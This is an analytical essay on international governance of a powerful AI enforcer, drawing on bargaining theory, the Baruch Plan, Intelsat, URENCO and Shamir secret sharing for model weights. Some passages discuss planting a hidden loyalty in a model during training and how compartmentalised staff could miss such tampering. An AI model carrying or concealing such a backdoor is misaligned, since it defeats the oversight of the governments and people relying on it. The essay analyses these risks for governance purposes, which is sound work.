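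The cost of war between nuclear powers would surely be far higher than 2. In the example, a rival would give up everything after the first period rather than fight a war that cost it more than 4, and losing several cities would probably be worse than that. It is also unclear what winning such a war would mean. Fearon's 2025 chapter compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. In his account, the side that cares more can prevail over a stronger opponent. A nuclear-armed rival might therefore rule out open war but look for a less destructive way to delay the enforcer.

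The model also assumes that a war settles the matter for good. Bombing a data centre would delay an enforcer, but the builder might have copies of the weights elsewhere and would still have its engineers. The model also has only two states, each acting as a single decision-maker, whereas an enforcer would alarm many governments at once, each with internal disagreements about what to do.

There is some historical evidence that the preventive motive contributes to war, but not that it is sufficient. German leaders ran a grave risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon still concluded that this fear probably worked together with other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about what the other would fight for. In *Declining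 Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues that the motive's strength depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to fall and how likely they think a later war is. Leaders facing a rival's enforcer would expect a fast and deep decline, but they might think a later war unlikely, since reducing that risk would be the enforcer's purpose.

In Fearon's model, states cannot keep their bargains because no third party can guarantee them. A trusted enforcer would provide that guarantee, so once the enforcer was running, the reason for preventive war would be gone. Preventive war remains a danger in the years before then, when the builder is already growing stronger and nothing yet forces it to keep its promises.

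### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced a similar problem in 1946, when it was the only state with atomic bombs and proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would handle every phase of the development and use of atomic energy, and no state would have a veto in it. The N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy* reported that the United States would stop making bombs when adequate controls were in force.

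The two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under the American proposal, described in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Washington would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the corresponding stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first. Smith (1946), an American diplomat, reported in a telegram that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Soviet negotiators argued that they could not bargain fairly while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce other countries. Neither side moved in the next six months, and the Soviet Union eventually abstained.

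Each proposed order would have left one side exposed. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have opened its laboratories and given up its path to a bomb while the United States still had an arsenal. If the ban came first, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making some. In terms of Fearon's model, each side was asking the other to let the balance of power shift against it and to trust the other's conduct afterwards.

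The negotiations might have failed even with a different order of steps. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents.

The Soviet Union could avoid both war and submission by building its own bomb. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on LessWrong, recounts that negotiations lasted until the first Soviet test in 1949, which ended the chance to create a central authority. The United States was by then the declining power in Fearon's sense, because its monopoly was about to expire, but it did not attack to preserve its position. Its restraint is one counterexample to a mechanical reading of Fearon's model. But the Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan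 because it expected to catch up. An enforcer agreement would forbid catching up, so a rival that distrusted the builder would have to act before the agreement took hold.

The United States would repeat Baruch's sequence if it built the enforcer alone, brought other states under inspection and then handed the system over. Its rivals would repeat Gromyko's sequence if they insisted that it give up its private copies before they accepted inspection. Building the enforcer jointly would avoid this choice, since neither side would hold a finished system while the other waited. Joint construction would work best between states that started with similar AI capabilities. If the United States already had better models, it would have to share some of them at the start, and would then be the one at risk if its partner took the technology and left.

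### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a project like the wartime Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China does. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that if these same assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have good reason to stop it. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

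They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war. The first is that its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then those rivals would not be racing, and the United States would have no one to beat. The second is that the project might stay secret, which they think unlikely because of its energy use, supply chains and the number of people involved. The third is that China might think it could win, which requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Spying creates a further difficulty, because the American lead disappears if rivals can steal the model's weights, and rivals have more reason to attack if they cannot.

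Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *r* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*r* on average, and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *r* is above one in nine. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

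The result depends heavily on assigning a lone winner a payoff of only 2. If racing alone were worth 12, each state would do better to race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner might lose control of its system, or lose its democracy to the few people who controlled the system, but governments may not agree. In another of their examples, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington does not. If Washington regards Chinese dominance as no better than the end of humanity, it will build despite the danger. A government that expected others to accept its enforcer peacefully would have still more reason to risk building alone.

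The authors also doubt that an agreement to hold back would need strong enforcement. Fear of the war that a race would bring might be enough to make rational states comply. If so, an AI verifier would suffice, and nobody would have to build the more dangerous enforcer. The case for an enforcer depends on the worry that fear will not be enough, for example because a leader is reckless or believes a secret project would go unnoticed. States that share this worry cannot escape the trap by mutual restraint alone, because somebody still has to build the enforcer.

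### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to interfere, and they want the prospect of interference to create stability. In 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As AI Frontiers summarises it, each major power watches the others' progress towards superintelligence and sabotages any project that threatens to give one state sole control, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes. Because every government knows this, none should attempt such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest placing data centres far from cities to limit the damage if one does.

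Sabotage avoids one weakness of Fearon's model, which is that war between nuclear powers would be enormously destructive. A state would lose little by launching a cyberattack, so its threat to launch one is easier to believe. It would also gain less than by winning a war, because the target can repair its machines and try again. Rivals could hardly tell a project to build a neutral global enforcer from a bid for domination until the builder handed the system over, and perhaps not even then, so they would have reason to sabotage both. A lone builder would probably need its main rivals' permission to finish, and they would have little reason to give it unless they had a share in the work.

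The AI Frontiers article argues that governments cannot see one another's progress well enough for this kind of deterrence to work. They would mainly watch chips, computing work and data centres, but better algorithms can bring a breakthrough without any visible building. American officials professed surprise at DeepSeek's R1, which its makers had no reason to hide. A government that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information about its progress. Progress may also come faster than spies can report it, and in the United States it is spread over at least a dozen laboratories, some with several sites. Spying may itself raise tensions, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods.

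The United States might take a stockpile of Chinese chips, intended for an ordinary cloud computing service, as evidence of a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design and fall permanently behind. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive system in 5 per cent of the periods in which spies check, and the spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those periods and 10 per cent of the others. Of every 1,000 checks, 45 would produce a correct alarm and 95 a false one, so only about a third of alarms would be correct. In the worked example of Fearon's model, however, a state attacks once it puts the chance of a decisive shift above 26 per cent, so it would attack on such an alarm even though it knew the alarm was probably false.

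The article also describes a spiral in which each side strikes because it expects the other to strike first. Fearon's 1995 article gives a condition under which this danger arises. Let *p*ᶠ be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p*ˢ its chance if it waits for the other side to attack. In a single dispute, with the prize again worth 1, no peaceful division will restrain both sides if *p*ᶠ − *p*ˢ is larger than their combined costs of fighting. If striking first raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the combined costs would have to be at least 0.2 to keep the peace. The combined costs of cheap sabotage might well be lower than that. Fearon doubted that states often face such an extreme case. European leaders in July 1914 saw a large advantage in striking first, yet their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more likely that the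 advantage of going first makes other disputes harder to settle.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about observation. They argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, which satellites and other national means of monitoring could find without exposing military secrets. They acknowledge that this may change if developers learn to train such systems across scattered sites or with much less computation. They therefore disagree with AI Frontiers mainly about whether the number of chips in use remains a good guide to what a laboratory can do.

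Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about what to do in the meantime. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Mueller considers threatening to retaliate against saboteurs, but points out that such threats work poorly when nobody can prove who carried out the attack. He also considers offering rivals transparency or a share in the technology, to make peace more attractive than attack. A joint enforcer project would offer both. Engineers from the rival state could report directly on the project's progress, although governments with nobody inside would still depend on satellite pictures and spies.

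## A multinational project as the builder

A rival that would sabotage a lone builder might tolerate a project in which it had a share. Four detailed designs for shared projects exist, all meant to build AGI rather than a global enforcer. But an enforcer would need a model at least as capable as those the projects would train, so the same choices about who joins, who votes and where the computers are located would determine who held the builder's advantage.

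### Four designs

The most centralised design is MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments that signed its treaty would make cloud-computing companies refuse any training run above a set size, with 10^24 FLOP as the suggested limit. They would also withhold AI chips from states that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules. Scientists at a single heavily guarded site would start with models about as able as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and move on to stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. The paper suggests Singapore as a neutral location, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

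The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The name refers to the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

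Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek. They reason that because a model costs nothing to copy, a leader can let its rival catch up at once by sharing it. A promise to share is not credible on its own, because a state could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. The two governments would therefore put so much money and talent into the joint laboratory that neither could build a better model alone. Each would receive its own version of the same underlying model and roughly half of the chips for running it.

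In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave the work to one or several companies, probably American, and encourage people, funds and governments everywhere to buy shares. He sees the present situation as a rough version of this. The model appeals to him because it relies on property law, which courts have tested for centuries, instead of a treaty organisation that someone would have to invent in a hurry.

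| Design | Who may join | Votes | Rival projects | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs | No rules given | Illegal above a compute limit | A neutral country |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders, then other states and large companies | By equity, with 52 per cent for the US | Members need approval above 10^27 FLOP, and other states that exceed it without permission lose AI trade | Half the compute in the US, half in other founding states |
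| Joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | The US and China | No rules given | Legal, but meant to lag behind | Not specified |
| Open global investment (Bostrom) | Anyone who can buy shares | By class of share | Legal or suppressed, depending on the version | Probably the US |

### Who is left out, and what a minority could block

MAGIC has the widest membership and the least clearly defined rights for members. The proposal acknowledges that open membership conflicts with security, so it would let many states join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research. A government could give up its right to train powerful models without any of its citizens ever working in the laboratory. The proposal contains no voting rules, so a signatory would have no defined way to stop a decision it opposed.

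The joint laboratory includes only the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib want to preserve the existing balance of power between those two countries. India or Russia would face two states with equal access to a model that nobody else could match. As equal partners, the two would presumably each need the other's consent for a new training run, but neither could block what the other did with its own copy afterwards.

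Bostrom's model leaves out people without savings. He concedes that populations in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, but points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. Shareholders' influence would depend on the class of share they held. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote, a second class carries ten and a third carries 1,000. If one share in every 1,000 were third-class and the rest were ordinary, the third-class shareholders could together outvote everyone else by 1,000 to 999. In that case, a foreign state with 20 per cent of the ordinary shares would collect about a fifth of the profits but cast only about a tenth of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but he also suggests that the strongest shares might go to "key parties" as founder shares. Foreign shareholders would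 have no special veto, whereas the host government could forbid products or halt development by law.

MacAskill gives the most precise rules, and they make clear who could block which decisions. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries that have stopped training frontier models and offers the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include the choice of laboratory, the limits on what the AI may be trained to value, the release of weights and the enforcement of the project's own agreements.

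If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision, and the other founders would have barely enough to supply them. Blocking a major decision would take more than a third of the votes. The eight smaller founders could not reach that alone, and neither could China if it bought every share on sale, but together they could.

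If companies bought the whole 23 per cent as non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent. It could then make every major decision alone, unless the treaty counted the non-voting shares in the total. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine could block a decision. The draft treaty at the end of his note leaves out this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. He describes the note as work in progress, and the omission may be an oversight, but without the condition four medium-sized allies would have no veto of their own.

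Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, acknowledges that the plan under-represents most of the world's population but says it may still be the best arrangement Washington would accept. China could join only as a later investor, on the presumption that the United States would refuse it as a founder. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, is not a founder either, because including it would make China less likely to join.

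### What Intelsat's members gained

The voting rules in MacAskill's plan have a precedent in Intelsat, which he and Rose Hadshar described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick victory that would impress developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three directors appointed by the president. In August 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Comsat, which had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed, became Intelsat's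 manager.

Votes depended on expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over very long distances, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. That share began at 60.1 per cent and could not fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen important matters, the Americans needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5 points. The British copy of the treaty, FCDO (1966), lists among these matters the type of satellite system, the standards for ground stations and the main headings of the budget. On some of them, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay such a decision but could not prevent it if those three sided with Washington. In practice, members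 made most decisions unanimously.

Washington got these terms quickly because it promised to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent agreements started in 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the network, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

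The allies benefited from the arrangement even though the Americans dominated it. Members received satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies won contracts in proportion to national investment when their price and quality were competitive. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and grew from 19 member countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983.

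### Why a satellite network is a weak analogy

Intelsat's members could wait more than eight years for better terms because nothing very bad could happen to them in the meantime. Even if Comsat had overcharged them, favoured American suppliers or interrupted their calls, they would still have had their armies, their undersea cables and the ground stations on their own soil. Their armed forces used separate satellite systems. An enforcer, by contrast, exists to act against its own members. If its manager misused it early on, the other members might never get the chance to renegotiate.

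The order of events is also less favourable for AI than it was for satellites. In 1964 every party expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Washington gave up long-term influence in exchange for speed and control over the early choices. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. MacAskill's draft treaty would postpone the permanent arrangements until five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that is sooner. At the growth rates in the scenario that runs to 2040, a leader that started level with its partner would be about three times its partner's size after five years. The Europeans could safely concede the early choices in 1964, but with AI those choices include the training of the model, when a hidden loyalty is easiest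 to plant.

Competition also restrained Intelsat. The Soviet Union launched a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, regional networks followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. A dissatisfied member could turn to these alternatives, but a party to an enforcement agreement would have none.

The allies would have more bargaining power in one respect than they had in 1964, when the United States needed them mainly for ground stations and radio frequencies. For AI, the United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making advanced chips, and MacAskill suggests that supplier states could threaten to withhold them. Their bargaining power would be greatest before the project began. MacAskill and Hadshar note that it could disappear once the United States had a domestic chip industry or enough chips to finish the project,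 so the suppliers would have to secure guarantees before then, both in writing and built into the hardware.

### Breakout by the host or the leading member

Breakout occurs when a member seizes or copies a shared system for its own use. The country that hosts the machines has the best opportunity to do this. The United States did something similar to Britain, its closest ally, after the Second World War. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing during the war that full cooperation on atomic energy should continue afterwards unless both countries agreed to end it. In 1946, as Bostrom recounts, the United States ended it alone through the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology the two had developed together. Britain then spent heavily to recreate that technology.

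A breakout from MacAskill's project might start with an order to a company. He names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, so the engineers and much of the training code would probably be in American laboratories under American law. If the new model turned out to be far stronger than expected, a president could declare an emergency, send the foreign staff home and tell the contractor to carry on. Washington would then have half of the project's chips, nearly all of its experienced engineers and whatever copy of the model was running. The other founders could outvote this decision, but the vote would matter only if Washington respected it. To guard against this kind of defection, MacAskill would split the weights, disperse the data centres and give every founder a kill switch, although he thinks Washington might refuse the switches.

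Bostrom puts more faith in shareholders than in treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, leaving the other parties no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. Rich and influential Americans who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

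His own historical example shows how little compensation might mean. The United States broke a treaty when it seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876 and 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was illegal and awarded the tribe about $100 million, which the tribe has refused because it wants the land. A government that lost its share in an enforcer would be in a similar position, since no payment would restore its influence over a system that could overrule it.

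Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, reports the objection that even the American government may be unable to credibly promise to respect investors. Bostrom replied that this affects how likely his model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds suggests investors still trust Washington. But defaulting on bonds makes it harder for a government to borrow again, and a government that controlled an enforcer might no longer need to borrow.

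China or the United States could break out of the joint laboratory without seizing anything, because each would already hold a complete model and half of the chips. Either country could keep improving its copy in secret. To protect against this, Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory always being ahead, but it would stay ahead only as long as both governments kept sending it their best people.

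### Know-how leaves with its people

A host country's seizure of a joint project would at least be visible, but an employee can take know-how out unnoticed, as Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany learned in the 1970s. They had set up URENCO to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Under the Treaty of Almelo, which established URENCO, all three governments had to approve any access by a citizen of another country.

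Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he joined a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in May 1972 and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but without clearance. In late 1974 he spent 16 days, unsupervised, translating the designs of two advanced German centrifuges. He got this access because nobody had told the three-nation commission that had to approve him, according to a file in the British archives summarised in *Part 1* (2021). The Dutch forced a security officer to retire as a result. Khan was also allowed to take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

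Khan may not have been a spy when he arrived, as the British file gives no grounds for thinking that he collected information for Pakistan before 1975. But India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and Laufer records that Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that September offering his services. He left in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, the year it completed working centrifuges based on one of the German designs. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

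Tighter security might have stopped Khan from stealing the blueprints. But he also knew how the parts fitted together and who could make them, and no inspection at the factory gate could have stopped him from taking that knowledge with him. After he went home, he kept asking former colleagues for information. A background check when he was hired would not have revealed an intention he probably formed two years later.

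MAGIC would bind its scientists with secrecy agreements, backed by the threat of prison, and bar them from similar work after they leave. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors gave up because nobody could serve him one in Pakistan. MAGIC's agreements would be equally useless against a scientist whose own government wanted him back.

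URENCO survived the affair. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that it had a plant in each of the three founding countries and another in New Mexico, and held nearly 30 per cent of the world enrichment market. Three states can evidently share a dangerous technology for decades without one of them taking it for itself. However, all three were allies, and they used the technology to sell fuel.

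In a joint enforcer project, foreign engineers would be invited to take part, and their governments would expect them to learn. Goldstein and Salib see the exchange of ideas between American and Chinese researchers as a benefit, because the aim is for both countries to advance together. The exchange would weaken the builder's control over know-how, but a project with 30 member states would also send home 30 groups of engineers, any of whom might sell their skills elsewhere.

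### Influence over a few decisions

MacAskill argues that the Americans would join his plan partly because it would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls. He puts political feasibility first among his requirements. He considers the most relevant alternative to be a US-only project, in which other countries would have no formal say.

His defence, in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that foreign governments need meaningful influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits of an international project. The United States would run everything else from day to day, which should make it more willing to join and spare the project much bureaucracy.

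Apart from the monopoly itself, the benefit he values most is that it should be harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He argues that a coalition of democracies is safer than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders want to be autocrats. Suppose that giving the AI biased values requires the consent of six of the nine founders, and that each founder's leader independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to be an autocrat. The chance that six or more of them do is then about 1 in 16,000. The chances are not really independent, since a powerful leader can bully allies and political moods cross borders, but the protection would still be considerable.

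Joint control covers only what the founders vote on. A breakout requires only one autocrat, in Washington, and the chance of that is still 10 per cent. The board would not vote on a hidden loyalty in the model either. Under MacAskill's rules the founders could insist that the model serve no single country or person, but the contractor's engineers would then train it under American management. Decisions about who prepares the training examples, who reads the logs and which team uses an unfinished model would probably count as ordinary business, which the United States can settle with its 52 per cent of the vote. Foreign governments would control the text of the rules but would have to trust the Americans to carry them out.

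MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest for a project that makes commercial AI, where an abuse would show up in prices or products and the partners could respond. For an enforcer, the few decisions that matter would have to include the daily handling of the weights and training data, so the project would lose much of the speed that makes his plan attractive to Washington. He has grown more hesitant about the idea since he wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only modestly and that companies will solve the safety problems for ordinary commercial reasons.

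### What shrinks, and what passes to a bloc

Within a multinational project, the builder's advantage over the other members shrinks most in rule-writing. If the treaty lets founding members veto changes to the definitions or thresholds, they no longer have to accept the builder's version. The builder's advantage in know-how also shrinks, to the extent that foreign engineers do the real work. Most of that gain would disappear if one country's company trained the AI while the other members paid for it.

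A multinational project reduces the risk of a hidden loyalty in the model less than the number of participating countries would suggest. An engineer who wants to plant one would have to deceive more colleagues, from countries with different interests, but those colleagues can catch only what they are allowed to see. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments to prevent leaks, and this would also stop them from noticing if someone in another compartment tampered with the model.

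The other three parts of the advantage mostly pass to the participating countries. MacAskill's plan gives custody of the model to nine governments instead of one, though the United States would still have the best opportunity to take it back. The bloc would also gain the head start, which would probably grow because he wants larger training runs to put the project decisively ahead of everyone else. If the project's model became an enforcer, its reports from foreign laboratories would go to a group in which five governments already share intelligence.

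A state outside the bloc might find a jointly built enforcer more alarming than one built by the United States alone. In the worked example of Fearon's model, China would prefer war if the builder's later chance of winning rose above about 58 per cent, and adding eight allies to the builder's side would not lower that chance. MacAskill proposes offering outsiders a share of the profits, access to the project's models and a commitment not to use AI against their sovereignty, and inviting China to invest. Beijing would have to weigh those promises against a machine it could not inspect and a vote that could not block any decision. Bostrom thinks that, at present, shares in an American company would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent.

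The joint laboratory, by contrast, would reduce all six parts of the builder's advantage between the United States and China, the two states most likely to fight over an enforcer, because each would have the same model, similar chips and engineers who had worked in the same building. Both would keep the full advantage over everyone else. Smaller states could do little to prevent this, so a preventive war would be less likely, but the two owners would have no reason to treat them fairly.

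## Dividing control of the finished system among its members

Under threshold control, a set number of members must act together before anyone can run or change the system, so a host gains little by seizing the chips and buildings. The mathematics is simple and nearly fifty years old, but it is hard to apply to something as large and as easy to copy as an AI model.

### Splitting a key

Engineers would first encrypt the weights, which scrambles the file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. Every member could store the scrambled file without being able to use it. The members would then divide the key among themselves.

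*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them restore it, while *k* − 1 of them reveal nothing. In the simplest case, *k* = 2, each party gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the first three parties hold the heights 10, 13 and 16. Together, the first and third parties can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. One party alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

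For a larger *k*, the line becomes a curve (a polynomial with *k* coefficients) that takes *k* points to determine. Real systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so every possible secret remains equally likely to anyone with too few shares.

Physical locks are impractical for the same job. Shamir recalled a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas with Shamir's method each would carry one number.

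### Paralysis and capture

If any *k* of *n* members can run the system, then any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by withholding their shares, because fewer than *k* remain. If seven states share an enforcer and *k* = 5, any five can run it and any three can block it. With *k* = 4, any four can run it or block it. A threshold below four would let two separate groups each run a copy, perhaps against each other.

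Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can "paralyze the activities of the group". Raising the threshold makes paralysis more likely but makes it harder for a few members to capture the system. Suppose each of the seven governments has a one in five chance of joining a plot to misuse the enforcer and a one in five chance of refusing a justified request to use it, independently of the others.

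| Shares needed | States that can block | Chance that plotters have enough shares | Chance that refusals block a justified request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.04% | 42% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.001% | 79% |

Requiring five shares instead of four makes capture about seven times less likely and paralysis more than four times as likely. These figures assume that members decide independently, which real governments do not. Three close allies could block a five-share system, and would need only one more partner to run a four-share system.

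Refusals would also come when the enforcer is most needed. The state under suspicion has the strongest reason to withhold its share, and with a threshold of five it needs only two allies to block action against itself. The members could reverse the default, so that the enforcer keeps running unless five of them agree to stop it, but then three states could keep it running when the other four wanted to stop it.

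### Nine founders and their switches

MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, would encrypt the weights "if technically feasible" and distribute the parts among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. The footnoted version suggests Shamir's secret-sharing method. On this reading, each founder would hold one share, even though the United States would have most of the votes on the board. The five founders that already exchange intelligence would be one share short of running the model, and the four that supply the chip industry could together block the other five.

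Eight founders could also run the model without the United States, and Washington might well reject that. Shamir's method allows unequal shares, so the founders could offer a compromise in which the United States holds five shares, the others hold one each, and running the model takes nine of the thirteen. Washington would then need four partners, and the other founders could not run the model without it.

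MacAskill wants the shared off-switches to stop the US government from taking over the data centres, half of which would be in the United States, once AGI exists. He does not say whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, and each founder had a 5 per cent chance per year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a given year would be about 37 per cent. A state planning to break a treaty, for example, would want to switch off the enforcer first.

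MacAskill's footnote describes a variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, that Washington might find easier to accept. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. This limits the damage one reckless government can do but weakens the protection against the strongest member. If ownership followed equity, the eight smaller founders together could destroy less than a quarter of the founders' chips. Soldiers occupying the building could also cut the line to a switch that works by signal before anyone uses it.

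### Where the weights come together

Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts magnetic cards from any three executives, rebuilds the signature key from them, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine holds no secrets between signatures, so nobody needs to guard it against inspection. But the whole key exists inside it briefly during each signing, so anyone who had tampered with the machine could copy the key.

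An AI model's weights must stay decrypted for as long as the system is working, because chips cannot calculate at full speed on weights encrypted in the ordinary way. The members would send their shares of the key to a data centre, which would decrypt the weights and load them into memory. An enforcer that monitors the whole world would have to keep them there day and night. Six founders would have agreed to decrypt the weights, but the country that hosts the data centre could then copy them without asking the founders again.

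The arrangement would also not cover a copy that the builder saved during training. Whoever creates a key and then splits it has seen the complete key. The members would therefore have to generate the key jointly and train the model on machines that encrypt the weights before anyone can read them.

Multi-party computation lets several parties run a model without ever assembling its weights. Each party holds a piece, and they compute the output together by exchanging scrambled intermediate results. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that the first such system to run a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word). At that speed, a 1,000-token report on a suspicious data centre would take three and a half days, and frontier models are far larger. The figure also assumes that the three parties follow the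 procedure honestly, which rival states would not assume of one another.

Protected hardware is much faster. Some chips can keep data and calculations in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot normally read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites tests in which this protection slowed the work by less than 7 per cent. Any practical system in the near future would therefore assemble the weights in one place and rely on the chips to hide them from the people who run the building.

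### Permissions built into the chips

A protected chip could receive the members' shares of the decryption key without letting the host see them. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an AI chip would record which software it started with and sign that record with a key built into the hardware. Outsiders could check the signature before sending the chip any sensitive data. In a joint enforcer, each government would run this check itself and release its share only to a chip running software it had approved. The chip would then rebuild the decryption key and decrypt the weights inside its sealed area.

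Other proposals would require authorisation before chips could run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the chips for a frontier training run start only after all the parties have approved the job with cryptographic signatures. That would prevent an unauthorised start but would not help if a member seized a system that was already running.

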